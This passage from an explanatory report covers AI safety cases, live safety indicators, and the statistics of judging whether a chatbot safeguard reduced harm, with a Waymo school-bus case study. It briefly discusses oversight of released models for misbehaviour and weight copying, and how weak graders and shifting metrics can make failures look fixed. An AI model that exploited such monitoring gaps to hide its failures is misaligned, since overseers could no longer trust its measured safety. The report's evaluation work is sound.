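| How will the company respond? | Retrain the model and check the share weekly. Remaining risk: a crisis spread over several short chats does not count as long |

The entry about remaining risk is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful one a year later. Without it, a new employee who reads that "the length problem" is closed would not know that the company never dealt with people who come back every evening for a short chat.

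Gohar and colleagues worked through two examples. One is a drone that has to detect other aircraft. Its sensors could disagree in glare or partial cloud, and the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The card records that the proposed fix isn't available on every model of drone and that the doubt remains unresolved. The other example is a program made of DNA, of a kind that might one day deliver drugs inside the body. The researchers have published 12 more cards for seven safety-critical systems.

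These examples show that people can fill in the cards for very different technologies. The researchers have not yet run user studies to test whether teams with cards catch more problems than teams without them. Several of the defeaters that the researchers found in earlier work amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The form discourages such vague defeaters because people filling it in have to say when and where a failure would happen.

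### Indicators that test a claim continuously

A card records a doubt somebody has already had. To notice a broken assumption early, the company can monitor it continuously. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, recommends safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has reason to think the claim no longer holds.

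A safety performance indicator would track the share of crisis conversations that are long. An ordinary dashboard might show average conversation length, but nobody would know whether a rise was good or bad. The indicator would raise an alarm when the share reached, say, 9%, at which point the overall failure rate would be 1.8%. If the share grew by five percentage points a month, the company would have about 13 days before it reached 11% and exceeded the company's limit. That is enough time to prepare a restriction but probably not to retrain a model, so a company that wants to retrain first would need an earlier alarm.

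This indicator is also easy to measure, because software can count messages without judging the quality of the replies, although it still needs a classifier to identify the crisis conversations. The company should track the failure rate in long conversations as well, because the calculation is wrong if that rate changes. Measuring that rate requires a grader and a regular random sample.

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to connect such indicators to the argument in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Their software stores the links between claims, evidence and indicators. When an indicator crosses its threshold or the model changes, the software identifies the claims that may be affected, and people decide how to revise them. This would automate much of the second step in the example's revision. They demonstrated the idea on a template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous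 help with cyberattacks, which is very different from a live product with millions of users. The most important quantity in such a safety case is the model's ability, which doesn't change from week to week as the mix of conversations can.

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, build on this proposal by giving templates for different kinds of argument and connecting the claims to live measurements. They also explain why a one-off safety case suits AI badly. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, so its safety case, once checked, stays largely stable until the next design change. But developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and a business that builds on someone else's model may get an updated version without warning. The researchers applied their approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate bids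 for contracts.

Automatic monitoring catches only the changes it has been set up to detect, and Gohar and colleagues note that such systems don't cope with changes of context. In the example, software could detect the rise in long conversations only because the company had written down its 5% assumption. The company therefore still needs to run open-ended searches through its usage and have someone check the results against the safety case.

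### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI started to adopt safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". The company argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaving models.

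In November OpenAI went further and introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's path from research through use by staff to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. The company treats the move from sealed research systems to everyday use by staff as a major change in risk, and relies on different safeguards afterwards.

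So OpenAI reconsiders its argument when a model's surroundings change, at least when the company makes the change. It does not seem to have said publicly that a change in what users do will reopen a safety case. According to 日本時事新聞, AI agents and human investigators check whether released models have been involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the models, and whether the models themselves have misbehaved. The company also investigates any failure of a safeguard, even if it did no harm. The long crisis conversations in the example would fit none of these categories, because the users have done nothing wrong and the model behaves as it did at launch.

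OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer. In it, OpenAI promises to reassess some models when changed use materially increases the risk, and says it may run lighter tests whenever it has reason to believe a model's risk has changed. But the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, not users in distress. Its six-monthly check also has an exception, like the European code's, for models whose capabilities haven't materially changed, so a sixfold rise in long conversations would not by itself prompt an update.

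OpenAI may well revise its safety cases without announcing it when it learns how people use its systems. Outsiders can see that it retrained ChatGPT and added tests for users in distress, but they can't see whether anyone rechecked the written argument for other claims that depended on the same assumption.

### Bias, false alarms and paperwork

People who have spent months arguing that a system is safe are poorly placed to find flaws in their argument. Gohar and colleagues warn that the search for defeaters depends on the analysts' judgment and creativity, and that confirmation bias can make it superficial. They hope that a checklist of categories will make the search more systematic. Usage data should also help, because it comes from users rather than the company's own staff. But analysts can still explain away an awkward cluster of usage, so it is safer for someone outside the product team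 to decide whether it counts as a defeater.

A cynical company could also fill its safety case with trivial doubts and resolve them all. The defeater card paper calls this "defeater hacking" and admits that its form doesn't prevent it. A reviewer can make this harder by identifying the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, then checking whether there is a card about it.

Live evidence can raise too many doubts. Suppose a company checks 200 indicators every week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It would get two false alarms a week, or about 100 a year. If the company acted only when an indicator crossed its threshold two weeks in a row, and the weekly errors were independent, it would get about one false alarm a year. This delays the response by a week, which is acceptable for most problems but not for something that could kill people within days. For the few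 indicators of such problems, the company should respond immediately and limit false alarms with a higher threshold or a larger sample. The company can also drop any indicator that isn't tied to a claim in the safety case.

The broadest objection to safety cases is that they produce documents instead of safety. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases, but acknowledge that critics have accused the method of giving false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although most practitioners believe it does. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that such cases will rest on "unprincipled judgements" and that companies under pressure will carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

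That criticism targets proposals to let safety cases decide how fast AI development should go. It applies much less to the chat assistant's case, because the company can count the failures and anyone with the data can check the arithmetic. The case also failed as soon as the mix of conversations changed, which a document written only for show would not do. But the top claim still includes a judgment that 2% is acceptable, which counting failures cannot settle. The company should explain how it chose that number.

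Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, raise the newer worry that a safety case may exist that nobody has really understood. Writing a good case used to show that the writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a fluent document in minutes, and companies are in a hurry to release. The researchers want the person who makes the decision to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. In the example, an executive might have to say what would happen to the overall failure rate if long conversations doubled again.

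The researchers tried the method on two examples: a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent, and the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In both, using the method changed the analysis as well as the documentation. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

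## Did the response reduce the risk?

After a company retrains a model, adds a classifier or restricts a feature, it usually reports that some number has fallen. Four quantities are easy to confuse at this point:

- how common the use is, or its prevalence
- how often the model responds badly to it
- how often people come to harm
- how much of any change the company's response caused.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress and how much less often ChatGPT gave bad replies, but not how many people came to harm.

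A chatbot's failure rate can fall while the number of people who get a bad reply rises. Suppose 1,500 people a week talk to a chatbot about suicide, and 150 of them get a bad reply. Retraining halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, but over the same period the number of people who raise the subject triples to 4,500 a week. Now 225 people a week get a bad reply, although the company can truthfully report that the failure rate fell by half. If the retraining mostly removed clumsy replies and left the rare ones that describe a suicide method, the number of deaths might not fall.

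### What a detector's mistakes do to the count

Companies find rare conversations with automated detectors, which can miss real cases or raise false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

A hypothetical service has a million users and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. At first 0.15% of users are real cases, and then that share halves.

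| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,500 | 750 |
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 675 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | about 2,350 | about 1,675 |

Only 57% of the flags are correct at the start. The rest are false alarms from the other 998,500 users, whose behavior hasn't changed. When the number of real cases falls by 50%, the number of flags therefore falls by only 29%, which understates the improvement.

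A standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from a 1978 paper on screening for disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two sources of flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

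In the example, that is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.15%. The formula cannot be used when a detector is as likely to flag an innocent user as a real case, because the denominator is then zero.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose staff check 10,000 users who are not real cases and find that the detector wrongly flagged ten of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence would then be between 0.06% and 0.21%, a very wide range for a company that wants to know whether a problem has halved.

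The drop in real cases is easier to estimate than the number of real cases. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that subtracting one flagged share from another cancels the false-alarm term. The developer can divide the drop in flags, 675, by 0.899 to get the correct answer of about 750 fewer real cases. A moderate error in the specificity hardly affects this answer, but it does affect the percentage drop, because that also depends on how many cases there were to begin with.

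All of this assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate before and after the response. A new safeguard can change that rate. If users learn that certain words trigger a hotline message, they may start writing more indirectly, and the detector will miss more of them. The number of flags would then fall even if just as many people were in danger.

### Correcting an AI grader

Several recent papers have adapted the same arithmetic to AI models that grade replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to a grader's scores and gives a confidence interval. It also proposes a way to choose which examples humans label so that the interval is as narrow as possible.

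*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines whether a developer can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for several models. This works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the reply. That is doubtful when a developer has just trained a model to sound caring, because the grader may score a warm but unsafe answer as safe. An alternative method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate that people found in a small sample of the new model's replies, then adjusts it according to how the grader's scores on the full set differ from its scores on the sample. PPI++ is expensive because it needs new human labels for each model, but it is safer when the new model writes differently.

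No formula can correct for a grader that misses almost all failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions for customers over several turns, and found that the grader caught only about 20% of the recurring kinds of failure. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but that was not evidence that those conversations were free of failures. With a grader this weak, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper presents that range as a rough illustration because it measured the 20% per kind of failure rather than per reply.

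### Retesting on old failures

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts through a model. The model fails 80% of the time on each of 100 hard prompts and 5% of the time on each of the 900 easy ones. On the first run, it fails about 80 of the hard prompts and 45 of the easy ones. The developer saves these roughly 125 failed prompts as a test set.

If the developer then reruns the same model on these prompts, the model fails about 64 of the 80 hard ones and two of the 45 easy ones, or 53% of the set. It failed all of them last time, so its failure rate appears to have dropped by nearly half, even though nobody has changed the model. Many of the easy prompts were in the set only because the model had failed them by chance, and it mostly did not fail them again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For the same reason, a reporter who retried only the requests that had worked on Grok in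 January would find that some no longer worked.

Developers can avoid this illusion by running the old and new models on the same prompts, provided the old model writes fresh replies rather than having its original failures counted again. The old model then fails 53% of the time. A new model that fails half as often on every prompt fails about 27% of the time, so the comparison correctly shows that the failure rate halved.

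Testing both models on the saved prompts favors the new one, because the developer saved those prompts when the old model failed them. Suppose each model fails 80% of the time on a tenth of 1,000 prompts and 5% of the time on the rest, but the tenth that one model often fails is unrelated to the tenth that the other does. Both models fail 12.5% of the time overall. On the 125 saved prompts, the old model fails 53% of the time when retested, and the new one only about 12.5%. The developer would report that failures had fallen by three-quarters, although the overall failure rate had not changed.

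Anthropic's stress test for relationship advice has this weakness. One remedy is to add an equal number of prompts that the new model failed and run both models again on the combined set. In the example, each model would then fail about 33% of the prompts. Another remedy is to compare the models on a random sample of conversations, if the sample contains enough failures. Both remedies show how the two models behave on the same requests, but not whether releasing the new model made users safer, since users may ask a different model different things.

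### Finding the cause

If bad replies fall after a company adds a safeguard, that is only weak evidence that the safeguard caused the fall, because other things have often changed at the same time, as they did when OpenAI and Anthropic retrained their models. The company also needs evidence of what would have happened without the safeguard.

The most reliable way to find out whether a safeguard reduced the risk is to hold back a comparison group. The company randomly chooses some users to keep the old version for a while and gives everyone else the new one. News stories, school holidays and changes in who uses the product affect both groups alike, so a difference between them very probably comes from the safeguard.

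Such trials have to be large when the use is rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis and a safeguard is meant to cut the share of these users who get a bad reply from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company needs about 430 users in crisis in each group, which means about 290,000 users per group overall. ChatGPT easily has enough users for this, but a start-up with 50,000 users could not run the trial. If one bad reply in a thousand leads to serious harm, the company would need over 300 million users in each group to detect a halving of that harm. In practice, a trial can measure bad replies but hardly ever deaths, so the company has to argue separately that fewer bad replies mean fewer deaths.

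Withholding a safeguard also leaves some people less protected. In this trial, about 20 people in the comparison group would get a bad reply that the safeguard would have prevented. Medical researchers accept that kind of harm when they don't know which treatment is better, and there is often doubt about AI safeguards too. Replika's removal of erotic role-play, for example, distressed the people it affected. The case for a comparison group is much weaker when the safeguard blocks instructions for suicide and earlier tests have shown that it works. A company can reduce the harm by keeping the trial small and short, showing crisis hotlines to both groups, and letting someone outside the product team stop it early.

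Staggered release is easier to defend because everyone eventually gets the safeguard. The company divides users into, say, ten groups and gives the safeguard to one more group each week, in random order. By the fifth week half the users have it, and the company can compare them with the half still waiting. Many companies already release updates in stages to catch technical faults, so the extra work is mainly choosing the order at random and recording who had which version when. However, the comparison lasts only a few weeks, which is too short to detect harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence.

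Sometimes a company has to protect everyone at once, as when Grok was altering photographs to undress people. It can still use an interrupted time series, which compares many measurements before the change with many after it. The earlier measurements show whether bad replies were already falling. If they fell steadily from 100 a week to 80 over the ten weeks before a safeguard, and from 80 to 60 over the ten weeks after it, the weekly average would be 22% lower afterwards. But the same fall would have happened without the safeguard if the earlier trend had continued.

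This design is stronger if it includes a second data series that the response could not have affected. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar for Replika by comparing the reaction to the removal with the same weeks of the previous year. Their study measured the harm a restriction caused, but developers seem to have published very few studies this strong that measure the harm a safeguard prevented. OpenAI's live trials of new ChatGPT models are the closest, though OpenAI has not published how large the trials were.

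### Keeping the measure the same

None of these comparisons works if the company changes its grader partway through. A grader change may explain why OpenAI's scores for an unchanged version of GPT-5 differed between two documents. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the grader's model, instructions and pass mark the same for the whole comparison. If it wants to switch to a better grader, it can run both on the same conversations for a while to measure how much the switch affects the scores.

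A frozen grader can also go out of date. One that was accurate on short, blunt replies may do worse on long, sympathetic ones, so staff need to check it against people's judgments for each new model.

### Users who go elsewhere

A company that counts only its own conversations may overstate how much a restriction reduced harm, because some users may have moved to a rival. Suppose a restriction stops 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations a day. If the users in 600 of those conversations take the same request to a rival that gives a harmful answer half the time, 300 harmful conversations a day still happen there. The restriction has then prevented 500 harmful conversations a day, rather than the 800 the company reports.

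A developer can see from its logs that a user stopped coming, but not why. It could ask both the restricted group and a comparison group what other services they use. Some people will lie or not reply, especially teenagers who have got round an age check. Volunteers who share their chats from several services would give better data, though people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. The developer could also recruit a panel, like the volunteers who donated prompts to Cheng and colleagues, and follow its members before and after a restriction.

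Figures from outside the industry, such as the number of calls to a crisis line or reports of intimate-image abuse, would include harm wherever it started. Many other things also affect these figures, so they could show the effect of a very large change but not of one company's update.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

In Austin, Texas, somebody other than the developer counted driverless taxis' failures before and after a fix, which is unusual. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras record vehicles that pass a stopped bus while its lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, which is illegal in Texas. From August 2025, some of those vehicles were cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company.

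Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every car had already been updated by then, so the recall itself did not change how they drove.

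| Date of the count | Waymo violations since August |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Early March 2026 | 25 (tickets issued) |

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, reported five violations since Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. The letter demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

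Four days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Atlanta's schools made the same request (Education Week, 2026).

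The five violations in the letter are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, three days before Waymo finished installing the update. If Waymo had published which version each car was running, readers could have checked this and compared updated cars with those still waiting for the update, as in a small staggered release.

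The later violations are better evidence of whether the response reduced the risk. One took place on 1 December, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, and the district had recorded five more in all by mid-January.

It is hard to tell from such small numbers whether the rate fell. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. About eight weeks passed between the end of the installation and the mid-January count. If three of those were school holidays, the five new violations amount to about one a week. The old rate would have produced about eight in that time, but even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

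The fortnight from 29 October to 14 November was unusually bad, so using it as the starting point makes the fix look more effective. The district's total rose by seven in that period, or about three a week, and the rate then fell by two-thirds. Some improvement was likely even without the fix, as it was for the 125 failed prompts.

The total then rose by only one between mid-January and early March, when a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued 25 tickets. That is a much clearer fall in the rate, even though the earlier count was of violations and the later one was of tickets. But it came two months after the update that was supposed to produce it, and Waymo, which had collected data on the district's buses in December, may have made further changes. The violations did not stop completely. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving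 a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin bus on 25 March.

A fix can also work as designed and still leave the danger in place. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Retesting for the software fault would have missed this because a person made the mistake. The district's cameras caught it because they record what the car does, whatever the cause. A ban on driving during school hours would also have prevented this violation.

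### Counts without a denominator

The cameras count violations but not the times a Waymo car waited for a stopped bus, so they cannot give the failure rate, and a rise in violations could just mean more Waymo traffic. NewsNation reports that the district had sent out more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August. Waymo's 19 are about 0.3% of that total, but without knowing what share of the traffic around school buses is Waymo's, we cannot tell whether its cars do better than human drivers, as Waymo claims. Even if they do, children could still be at risk every week.

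The district has data on other drivers' weekly violations, which could serve as a comparison because holidays, broken cameras and changed bus routes would affect those drivers as well as Waymo. If Waymo's violations fell after the update while other drivers' violations stayed level, the evidence that the update worked would be much stronger.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin, most of the known violations happened before Waymo finished the update, so NHTSA must be counting incidents elsewhere or ones that the district never reported.

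The fix may have reduced the risk even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, because the period after it was much longer. With invented numbers, ten incidents in the two months before the update and 20 in the year after it would put two-thirds of them after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Waymo was also driving in more cities by then. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that time and a citation requires a camera.

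### Who can check

Austin's schools could count incidents without Waymo's permission because the cameras were on their own buses. Chatbot conversations, however, are on the developer's servers, so outsiders have to ask for access to find out whether a safeguard worked. A useful check would need random samples of conversations from before and after the change, the grader's error rates, and the dates of all other changes made around the same time. The people doing the check would not necessarily have to read the conversations. With the kind of access Anthropic gave outsiders in its pilot, a group could run the same analysis on conversations from both periods, using a detector with fixed categories instead of clusters.

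Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have had closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees now have much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

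People working inside a company can check things that published scores don't show, such as whether the comparison group was random, whether the grader changed halfway through, and how many other measures the company tried before finding one that improved. They could also rerun an old model on a new test. How much they help users in distress or people seeking advice depends on what they are asked to examine, and each of OpenAI's four evaluators works within an agreed scope. Transluce seems best placed to do this work, since it has already tested dozens of models with simulated users in crisis. With access to real traffic, it could check whether OpenAI's 65% reduction in bad replies has lasted.
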